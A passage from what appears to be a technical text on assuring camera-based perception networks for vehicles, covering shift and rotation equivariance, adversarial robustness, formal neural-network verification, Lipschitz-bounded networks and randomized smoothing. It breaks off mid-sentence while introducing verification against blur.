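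The method is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector. A controller can correct for a ten-centimetre error in lane position, but it cannot correct in the same way for a detector that reports an empty road when someone is standing on it. The detector's makers would have to express the tolerance as the length of time it can miss a person. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If the person first comes into view at 40 metres, the car has 26 metres to spare, or about 1.9 seconds. At 30 frames per second, the detector can miss the person in about 56 consecutive frames before a collision becomes unavoidable. Engineers can specify that limit, but to show how rarely the detector exceeds it, they would still have to count encounters with pedestrians.

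## Sensitivity to shifts and rotations, and networks built to respect them

From one video frame to the next, the image of a pedestrian may move by only a pixel or two, and the network's output should not depend on such a small movement. Convolution provides this stability, but the downsampling between convolutions removes it, although engineers long assumed that convolution was enough to ensure it.

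An operation is equivariant to shifts if shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, and invariant if the output stays the same. For an operation *f*, an image *x* and a shift *S*:

```
equivariant:   f(S(x)) = S(f(x))
invariant:     f(S(x)) = f(x)
```

When a pedestrian in the image shifts one pixel to the left, a classifier should still output "pedestrian" (invariance), while a detector should shift its bounding box by the same amount (equivariance).

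Convolution is equivariant to shifts because the filter applies the same weights everywhere, so when an edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter's response to it also moves one pixel to the right. ReLU acts on each value separately, so it preserves this equivariance. Many networks then average each output grid into a single number (global average pooling), which does not depend on where the values are in the grid. Without downsampling, such a network would give the same scores for every shift, apart from effects at the image borders.

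### How downsampling breaks the property

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, demonstrates the problem by max-pooling eight numbers in pairs:

```
signal                   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1
larger of each pair       0   1   0   1

shifted by one step      0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0
larger of each pair       1   1   1   1
```

After the shift, the alternating pattern is gone and the average has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

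Max pooling takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair of values and then keeps every second result. For the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, wrapped around at the end, the maximums are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Taking the maximum is equivariant to shifts, but the subsampling that follows breaks this because shifting the signal by one position changes which half of the values it discards.

This is a case of aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per turn. By the sampling theorem, samples can represent a signal faithfully only if their rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Keeping every second pixel is therefore safe only for patterns that take at least four pixels to repeat. Sharp edges contain faster variation, which subsampling turns into false coarse patterns that depend on the edge's exact position.

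A convolutional classifier gives the same output when an image is shifted by an exact multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give this factor as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a common image classifier, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) still calls pooling "equivariant by nature", which is true only for shifts by these multiples.

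### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested whether shifting an image by one pixel changed the top class chosen by six trained networks. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When they moved the crop taken from the photograph, the top class changed for 5% to 14% of images in the five networks for which they list figures. When they shrank the photograph, placed it in a black frame and moved it one pixel within the frame, the top class changed for 11% to 29%. They applied the same kind of shift to every image and did not search for one that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

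The networks were trained on randomly shifted crops, but Azulay and Weiss found that they had learned invariance only for images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face in close-up. The rate of changed answers was near zero for test images that closely resembled training images, but approached 30% for the least similar images, even with ordinary crops. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also concludes that training on shifted images helps with small shifts but does not enforce invariance. This makes a safety case harder to build, because the networks are least stable on unusual scenes, for which developers have the fewest test images.

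### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang inserts a blur between the two steps of max pooling, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the eight-number example gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. These outputs are closer than they were without the blur, and their averages are equal. In layers that downsample by moving the filter two pixels at a time, Zhang moves it one pixel at a time instead, then applies the ReLU, the blur and the subsampling in that order.

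Blurring slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet in every network that Zhang tried, even though it discards detail. On small images, with shifted training examples, the strongest blur lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Zhang measures stability as consistency, which is how often a network gives the same class for two random shifts of one image. Blurring raised the consistency of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, from 89.2% to 91.3%, so about four fifths of the inconsistency remained.

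ReLU is one reason blurring cannot guarantee invariance. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, a signal contains a single 1, and a shifted copy has it one place to the left. Blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for the original and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the copy. Both add up to 8, so their averages are equal. But if the next layer has a bias of −5, ReLU leaves a single 1 for the copy and only zeros for the original, where the feature is lost. Whether this happens depends on the trained weights. When Azulay and Weiss repeated their black-frame test on Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

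### Choosing the sampling grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, retain subsampling but change which values it keeps. Keeping every second value in a row of numbers means keeping either the even positions or the odd ones, and ordinary subsampling always makes the same choice. A shift of one step moves values from even positions to odd ones and vice versa, so the network can still keep the same values if it selects the positions they moved to.

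Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the energy of each grid (the sum of its squared values) and keeps the one with the highest energy. In the earlier example, the pairwise maxima were 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. One grid holds 0, 1, 0, 1, with an energy of 2, and the other holds 1, 1, 1, 1, with an energy of 4, so the method keeps the second. After a shift the two grids swap places, but the one with more energy still holds 1, 1, 1, 1, so the output is the same. An image has four grids instead of two, and the network uses the same grid for every channel in a layer.

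The outputs are identical apart from their position, and ReLU keeps them that way, so the network is invariant even before training. Exact ties in energy can break this invariance, but they are rare. In two versions that also blur, they affected 2 and 10 of 50,000 images.

The guarantee covers circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Filters that extend past one edge of the image must also read pixels from the opposite edge. Training on shifted images removes most of the adaptive method's accuracy advantage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network trained that way scored 94.3% with ordinary subsampling and 94.6% with the adaptive method plus a light blur.

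### Applying each filter in every rotation

Convolution has no built-in equivariance to rotation. If the example image from the first section turns by 90 degrees, its vertical edges become horizontal and the edge filter outputs zero. An ordinary network has to learn a separate filter for each orientation.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, instead apply every filter in four orientations. With *w_r* for the filter *w* turned by *r* quarter turns, the first layer computes

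```
y(r, i, j) = b + sum over u, v of  w_r(u, v) · x(i+u, j+v),    r = 0, 1, 2, 3
```

Each filter now produces four grids. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each grid and moves it to the next place in the cycle of four. A filter in the next layer reads all four grids, and its rotated copies must follow the same cycle, so each layer responds to quarter turns in the same way. Taking the maximum over the four orientations at the end makes the answer invariant to these turns. A larger version adds mirror images, for eight copies of each filter.

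Taking that maximum after every layer works less well. On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, it gave an error of 3.21%, compared with 2.28% when the network kept the orientations until the end. Early pooling discards information that later layers need about how parts are turned relative to one another.

Although objects in CIFAR-10 usually appear upright, the eight-copy version cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. The gain was smaller when the training images were shifted and mirrored, with error falling from 5.61% to 4.94%.

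Cohen and Welling call the computation added by rotating the filters negligible, but the convolutions also require more computation. To keep the number of weights constant, Cohen and Welling halve the number of filters and apply each one in four orientations, which produces twice as many grids. Every filter after the first layer also reads twice as many grids, so these layers need about four times as many multiplications.

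The table lists what each repair changed. It does not rank the repairs, because the networks and tests differ.

| Repair | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (Zhang) | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, shifted crops | 76.2% → 77.0% | 89.2% → 91.3% | Up to 12% more time, measured on a smaller network |
| Adaptive grid (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18 on ImageNet, circular shifts | 64.9% → 67.1% | 80.4% → 100% | 46% more time |
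| Four rotations (Cohen and Welling) | Seven-layer network on rotated digits | 95.0% → 97.7% | Not reported; exact for quarter turns by design | About four times the multiplications in most layers |

### Borders, fractions of a pixel and perspective

When a camera turns slightly, new pixels enter at one border of the image and others leave at the opposite one, so the shift is never circular. Each network layer spreads the difference further into the image. Chaman and Dokmanić tested this on CIFAR-10 with ordinary borders and shifted crops. Consistency for ResNet-18 was 90.8% with ordinary subsampling and 95.1% with either their method or Zhang's strongest blur, so their method lost the large advantage over blurring that it has on circular shifts. Combining the two gave 96.3%. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that realistic one-pixel shifts still fool networks built for circular shifts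 11% of the time.

Real movements also rarely equal a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested the effect of this on a vision transformer, a different type of network that also downsamples. With adaptive polyphase sampling, consistency was 100% for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel shifts. A version designed to suppress aliasing throughout reached 99.5% for whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% for half-pixel shifts. That seems the better trade-off for a moving camera, although these were circular shifts too. Such designs require care at every layer. For example, *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a normalisation layer, which rescales values by their standard deviation, respects fractional shifts only if it calculates that deviation across the positions in the image.

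Perspective is a bigger obstacle, because camera movement seldom shifts the whole image by the same amount. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres sideways, a pedestrian 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels in the image and a wall 50 metres away shifts by 2. The pedestrian also grows in the image as the car approaches, and none of the three repairs covers changes of size. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) finds an equivariance for a flat patch when the camera moves in depth, but gives a 180-degree camera turn as a case where none exists.

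The rotation guarantee has a similar gap. A car's camera may roll by a few degrees on a bad road but not by 90, so exact equivariance to quarter turns covers none of its ordinary movement. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that Cohen and Welling's CIFAR-10 networks are only approximately equivariant even to quarter turns, because they move odd-sized filters over even-sized grids in steps of more than one pixel. For example, a three-wide filter that moves two pixels at a time across eight pixels never reaches the last one. If the image turns by 180 degrees, the filter instead misses the pixel that used to be first.

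### Results for detectors

The same weakness affects object detectors. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) retrained two common detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, with Zhang's blur and shifted the test images by at most one pixel. Robustness improved by about 30% on every measure, but the paper calls the blur a partial solution. Comparable measurements on newer detectors are hard to find.

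Adaptive polyphase sampling alone does not suit a detector. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) explains that when the input moves, the output moves by an amount that depends on which grid the layer chose. This matters for a network that reports positions, though not for a classifier that averages over them. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) pairs the downsampling with an upsampling layer that restores exact equivariance, and the rule for choosing the grid is learned during training.

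The evidence on rotation is more recent and comes from aerial images, where objects can point in any direction. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) compared strictly equivariant networks with approximately equivariant ones. The strict networks had a lower equivariance error and detected objects better. The approximate ones became more equivariant as they trained, whereas earlier work on classification had found the opposite. These results support strict equivariance for drones whose cameras point straight down, but they provide little evidence about cars, whose cameras see nearly everyone upright.

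### Whether the guarantee replaces tests

A 224×224 image has 50,176 circular shifts. For a network with adaptive polyphase sampling, one test can cover all of them, but cameras do not produce circular shifts. For real shifts, the developer has only measured consistency, which is the same kind of evidence as any other test result.

An assessor can trace equivariance to code, an advantage that few other requirements on a network share. Without interpreting any weights, the assessor can check how each layer treats borders, selects a grid and breaks ties. The developer would have to repeat the check after moving the network to the vehicle's processor, since coarser rounding could produce more ties.

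Even a guarantee of perfect consistency under shifts would not ensure that a network's answers are right. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* notes that a network which always outputs zeros is truly shift-invariant. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, their network remained 100% consistent but was right only 44.8% of the time. In a vehicle, consistency can make a miss last longer. An unstable detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next, after they have moved by a pixel, while a perfectly stable one would keep missing them until something other than their position changed.

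The developer therefore still has to test shifts, and should report more than an average score. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) criticises judging shift equivariance by scores averaged over a data set, and examines how a detector's results vary across a whole set of shifts. For example, the unmodified transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* classifies 82.0% of test images correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at every whole-pixel shift tested. The alias-free version scores 81.8% and 81.3% on the same two measures.

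## Sensitivity to small perturbations, formal verification and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A one-pixel shift can change a network's answer by accident, and an attacker can deliberately search for changes that do the same. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is turned green. They call the example arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread traffic signs, including one on which somebody had altered a digit.

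Such adversarial examples would matter to a certifier even if nobody ever attacked a car, because the requirement they violate, called local robustness, is one that engineers can write down in a single line:

```
for every image x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε:    class(x') = class(x)
```

Here *x* is a given image and ε is the largest change allowed. Two common measures of the size of a change are the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values in this section run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the largest ε for which the statement holds the maximal safe radius of the image.

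### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 307,200 pixels in a greyscale camera image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. No one could see the difference, but every change raises the score, and together they raise it by 307,200 × 0.01 / 255, or about 12. In the first section, a lead of one point was enough to decide between "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

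Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, by about 0.02. The effects of individual pixels mostly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and that square root is about 554 here. This explains why random sampling can miss a narrow weakness, a limitation Levy and Perl acknowledge.

A convolutional network behaves like a single weighted sum as long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output and no max-pooling unit selects a different input. Backpropagation can calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel as easily as every weight, so an attacker can use it to find the direction in which to change the pixels. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in that direction and moves the image back within ε of the original whenever it goes further.

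Depth makes the problem worse. If each of eight layers can double the size of a difference, a change of 0.01 at the input can grow to 2.56 at the output. The weakness comes partly from the network's structure, with its many inputs and layers, and partly from training, which sets the weights without constraining them to be small in the directions an attacker would use.

### Writing the network as constraints

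A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Formal verification can prove it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, translate the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Convolutions are already linear and translate directly. For a ReLU with input *s* and output *r*, they add a binary variable δ and a constant *M* larger than any value that can occur:

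```
r ≥ 0               r ≥ s
r ≤ s + M·δ         r ≤ M·(1 − δ)
```

With δ = 0 the constraints force *r* = *s*, and with δ = 1 they force *r* = 0. Max pooling needs similar variables to record which value is largest. A last group of constraints requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. A general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust around that image. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time it always gives the right answer.

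### Passing a set of images through the network

The other family of methods starts with the set of all allowed images and calculates what each layer can turn it into. Part of a toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey illustrates the difficulty. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

```
z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)      z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2)
```

The simplest method, the interval method, computes a lower and upper bound for each number. Both *z1* and *z2* lie between 0 and 2, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 + 3·2 = 8 for *y*. But *y* never exceeds 6, because *z1* reaches 2 only when *x2* = 1 and *z2* reaches 2 only when *x2* = −1. The method therefore cannot prove that *y* stays below 7, even though this is true. Such a method is called incomplete, but it is still sound, meaning that it never proves anything false.

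Splitting into cases recovers the exact answer:

| z1 | z2 | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 4·x1 − 2·x2 | 6 |
| zero | positive | 3·(x1 − x2) | 6 |
| positive | zero | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero | zero | 0 | 0 |

Two ReLUs give four cases, and *N* ReLUs can give 2^*N*. A verifier only needs to split unstable neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive within the set. If *x1* is between 0.5 and 1 and *x2* is between −0.1 and 0.1, both sums are always positive and one case is enough. Small sets of images are therefore much easier to verify than large ones.

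*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) describes the set more precisely than intervals do. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image, several generator images, and linear constraints on how much of each generator may be added. A convolution maps one ImageStar exactly to another. The program convolves the anchor and the generators, adds the bias only to the anchor, and leaves the constraints unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the exact version splits the set in two. The approximate version keeps a single set and replaces the ReLU's graph with a triangle that contains it. For an input *s* between −3 and 1, the triangle admits every output *r* with *r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *s* and *r* ≤ (*s* + 3)/4.

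Tran and colleagues applied this method to VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers, using 20 photographs of bell peppers. They applied 96% to 98% of an attack that fools the network, then checked whether the network would still answer "bell pepper" if that share rose slightly. For VGG16, they proved that it would for 85% of the photographs, but the increase was at most two ten-millionths of the attack. They conclude that all such methods, including their own, scale to large networks only when the range of inputs being checked is small.

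A hybrid zonotope describes a set using continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1, so it can represent both branches of a ReLU without splitting the set into separate pieces. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, rewrite the convolutional network as an equivalent fully connected one, delete neurons that barely affect the next layer, and add an error interval to cover what the deleted neurons could have contributed. A setting determines which ReLUs they treat exactly and which they enclose in a triangle.

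On 1,000 images of handwritten digits with their bright pixels darkened, the method proved slightly more images robust than α-CROWN, a fast bounding method, but took longer. With the strongest darkening and the larger of two networks, it proved 68.8% of the images robust at 3.6 seconds per image, while α-CROWN proved 66.7% at 0.66 seconds per image. Zhang and Xu also reduced a CIFAR-10 network from 62,464 neurons to 3,295 for the analysis, which then took about three seconds on average. They do not report how many CIFAR-10 images they proved robust, and an analysis can be fast because its bounds are too loose to prove anything.

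### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given requirement is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the network becomes linear once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, and linear programming can then quickly determine whether a violating input exists with that pattern. Proofs that the problem is NP-hard usually translate 3-SAT, which is already known to be NP-complete, into a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

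Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0, and a single ReLU detects this:

```
ReLU(B − A − C)  =  1 if the clause fails, 0 otherwise
```

The network needs only one hidden layer, and its first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause holds. Because inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, the second output sums *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all variables. This sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether the first output can be 1 while the second is 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

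*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this translation, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. The organisers already know the answer to each puzzle, so the benchmark tests the verification tools themselves.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Trained networks are not designed to be hard to verify, and on many images most of their neurons are stable, so experiments are needed to show how well verification tools work in practice.

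### What the tools handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splits unstable neurons only when the bounds are too loose.

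| Problem set | Network | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 13,000 parameters, no images | Ten properties of the advice given |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly one-bit weights | The sign stays the same under pixel changes |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | The class stays the same under pixel changes |
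| Object detection | YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller one, images 52 pixels wide | At least one box still finds the object |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG16, 138 million parameters | The class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 values change |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool may fail on any of them. The largest network has only 18 problems, some of which involve changing a single pixel.

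One of the new benchmarks gives a better idea of the limits of verification. Its proposer trained six seven-layer convolutional networks specifically to make verification easier, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier reached no answer for 2,994 of the 60,000 images. Those failures alone took about 35 days of computing, even though the images were at most 64 pixels wide.

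Researchers have tried to save time by reusing proofs. If a tool has already proved that every point in some set at a middle layer leads to the right answer, it can stop early on any later problem whose possible values at that layer all fall inside the set. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) applied this to requirements where an attacker may change a few pixels to any value. There seem to be many chances for reuse, since a 28×28 digit image has about 80 million possible choices of three pixels, but the paper's method for choosing where to store the proofs was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of reusing them. A reusable set has to include the unstable neurons of every problem it covers, and once there are too many, the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

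An assessor would also have to trust the verification tool, which is a complicated program. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That is impressive, but software whose output goes into a safety case isn't normally developed this way.

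Rounding can make a proof unreliable even when the verification tool has no bugs. Many proofs assume exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision, so a violation close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the order of additions. The 2026 rules settle such cases by specifying one version of one reference program. A proof about the network on the training computer does not automatically hold on a car's processor.

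### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training calculates bounds on the scores for all images within ε of each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss those bounds allow. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, uses the same lowest-and-highest arithmetic as the toy example. Plain intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and make the network too conservative, so newer versions described by Das and colleagues bound only a small, well-chosen part of the region or combine the bounds with PGD attacks.

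Researchers usually measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves it will still classify correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the six networks, which they describe as state of the art. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64 photographs.

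| Data | Largest change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

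The 18-layer network in the previous section classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Making a network provably robust to changes of two brightness steps lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by roughly ten percentage points, and making it robust to eight steps lowers it by nearly forty.

The unresolved images also make it hard to compare the networks. At 2/255, the wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but some of its unresolved images may well be safe, so its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, and finding out would take more computing time.

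### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A different approach needs no verifier. The Lipschitz constant *L* of a network is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, here with both measured in the l2 norm:

```
‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖
```

Suppose the network's top class leads the runner-up by a margin *m*. For the answer to change, this lead has to fall to zero. The lead is the difference between two scores. If the output vector moves by a distance *d*, the worst case is that one score falls by *d*/√2 while the other rises by *d*/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·*d*. Since *d* is at most *L* times the change in the image, no perturbation smaller than

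```
r = m / (√2 · L)
```

can change the class. The same holds for every other class, because each trails by at least *m*. With a margin of 0.5 and *L* = 1, the certified radius is 0.35.

The Lipschitz constant *L* of a whole network is hard to determine, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. ReLU's constant is 1 because it never increases the distance between two inputs. With eight linear layers of norm 2, the bound is 256, and the certified radius for the same margin falls to 0.0014, about a third of one brightness step on a single pixel.

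The true constant may be much smaller than 256, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Finding its exact value is also a hard problem. Dividing the final scores by 256 lowers the bound to 1 but also divides the margin by 256, so it doesn't help. Developers therefore have to impose the limit during training, so that the network learns to produce wide margins without large norms.

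### Orthogonal layers and sorting

Dividing each layer by its norm keeps the product at 1, which controls *L*, but it can also shrink the margins between classes until they almost disappear. A layer that leaves lengths in one direction unchanged may multiply those in all other directions by 0.3. After eight such layers, a difference between two classes can be reduced to 0.3^8, or about 0.00007, of its original size.

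An orthogonal layer, whose weight matrix satisfies *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*, avoids this by preserving the length of every input, as a rotation does. This condition is awkward to enforce for a convolution because it must hold for the whole operation, not for each filter separately. One solution uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrapped-around borders into a separate small matrix for each frequency. Each of these matrices can be made orthogonal with the Cayley transform, (*I* − *A*)(*I* + *A*)⁻¹, where *A* is any matrix that changes sign when transposed (and conjugated, since the Fourier transform produces complex numbers). Training can then adjust *A* while the layer stays orthogonal.

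ReLU then becomes the weak point, because it sets negative values to zero and so shortens the vector. For example, it turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). GroupSort instead divides the values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, both (3, −2) and (−2, 3) become (3, −2). This operation is non-linear, as it has to be, but it only reorders the values, so the vector keeps its length. Sorting also never moves two inputs further apart, so it keeps the Lipschitz factor at 1.

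The gain is visible in a network that has to calculate the absolute value of a number *x* without any layer of norm above 1. The first layer produces the pair (*x*/√2, −*x*/√2), which has the same length as *x*. For *x* = 4 the rest works out like this:

```
                       after layer 1      after step        weights of layer 2    output
ReLU                   (2.83, −2.83)      (2.83, 0)         (0.71,  0.71)         2
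GroupSort              (2.83, −2.83)      (2.83, −2.83)     (0.71, −0.71)         4
```

The ReLU network loses half the signal in a single step, and in a classifier that would be half the certified radius.

Once such a network is trained, certifying a prediction takes almost no computation beyond the run that produces the scores. A subtraction and a division turn those scores into the certified radius, so a car could calculate it for every frame. An assessor can check the norms layer by layer. Power iteration, the usual way of measuring them, approaches each norm from below, so stopping it too early makes the calculated *L* too small and the certified radius too large.

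### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides an l2 certificate for a network whose Lipschitz constant nobody knows. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most frequent class as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability *p* > ½, that answer is certain to stay the same within

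```
r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the images that the network assigns to the winning class all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The cloud's centre then starts Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations inside the boundary, and the class keeps its majority until the centre crosses. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99 the radius is 0.58.

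Because the method only needs the network's outputs, it works for a network of any size, including full-size ImageNet classifiers that exact verifiers cannot handle. But the probability *p* has to be estimated by sampling. If the network assigns 10,000 noisy copies to the same class, then by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.80 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies the radius grows only to 0.95. To certify every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video with 10,000 copies, a car would have to run its network 300,000 times a second. Raising σ increases the radius without more copies, but the network then has to recognise pedestrians through heavier noise and makes more mistakes.

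| Approach | What the certificate covers | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training with a verifier | Every change within an l∞ limit, if the verifier finishes | Up to 1,000 seconds in the 2026 benchmark |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Every change within an l2 radius | One run of the network |
| Randomized smoothing | Every change within an l2 radius, with a stated small chance of error | Thousands of runs |

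Certified accuracies from the three approaches are not directly comparable, because an l2 radius and an l∞ limit describe different sets of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An l2 radius of 0.35 allows all of them to change at once by up to 0.35/√3,072 each, or about 1.6/255, which is less than an l∞ limit of 2/255 allows, but it also allows a single value to change by 0.35, which is far more.

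### What a radius of 0.35 leaves out

Changing one colour value from black to white is a perturbation of size 1, nearly three times the certified radius in the example, so a single dead pixel in the sensor could exceed that radius.

The guarantee is weaker for real camera images than for the small benchmark images, because a fixed l2 radius allows less change per pixel as the number of pixels grows. On a 640×480 greyscale image, a radius of 0.35 allows all pixels to change at once by only a sixth of one brightness step. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of one step has an l2 size of about 2.2, which is outside the certified radius. Such noise usually won't change the network's output, since random changes mostly cancel, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

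A larger radius would not solve the problem. Suppose a pedestrian covers 20×50 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.3 in brightness. The distance between the images with and without the pedestrian is 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5. Thin fog that lightens every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by about 55. Any radius large enough to include the fog would also include the image without the pedestrian, so the certificate would guarantee that the network gives the same answer whether or not the pedestrian is there.

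Kouvaros and Lomuscio found the same mismatch with the l∞ norm. On their scale, a brightened handwritten digit that anyone can read was 17.16 from the original, while a version covered in noise, whose correct label is much less clear, was closer, at 16.02.

These certificates rule out failures in which an invisible change to the image flips the answer. They help against an attacker who can alter the image data slightly, but have little bearing on the hazards that road-vehicle standards mainly address, such as glare or a person in an unusual pose. Like perfect consistency under shifts, a certificate does not show that the answer was right, because the calculation gives a radius for a missed pedestrian as well as for a detected one.

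### Verifying against brightness, blur and camera movement

Verification does not have to use a ball of pixel changes, though. Engineers can instead describe the change they actually expect, using a few numbers. A brightness and contrast change replaces every pixel *p* by μ·*p* + ν, with the same μ and ν for the whole image. Increasing blur can be written as a gradual mixture:

```
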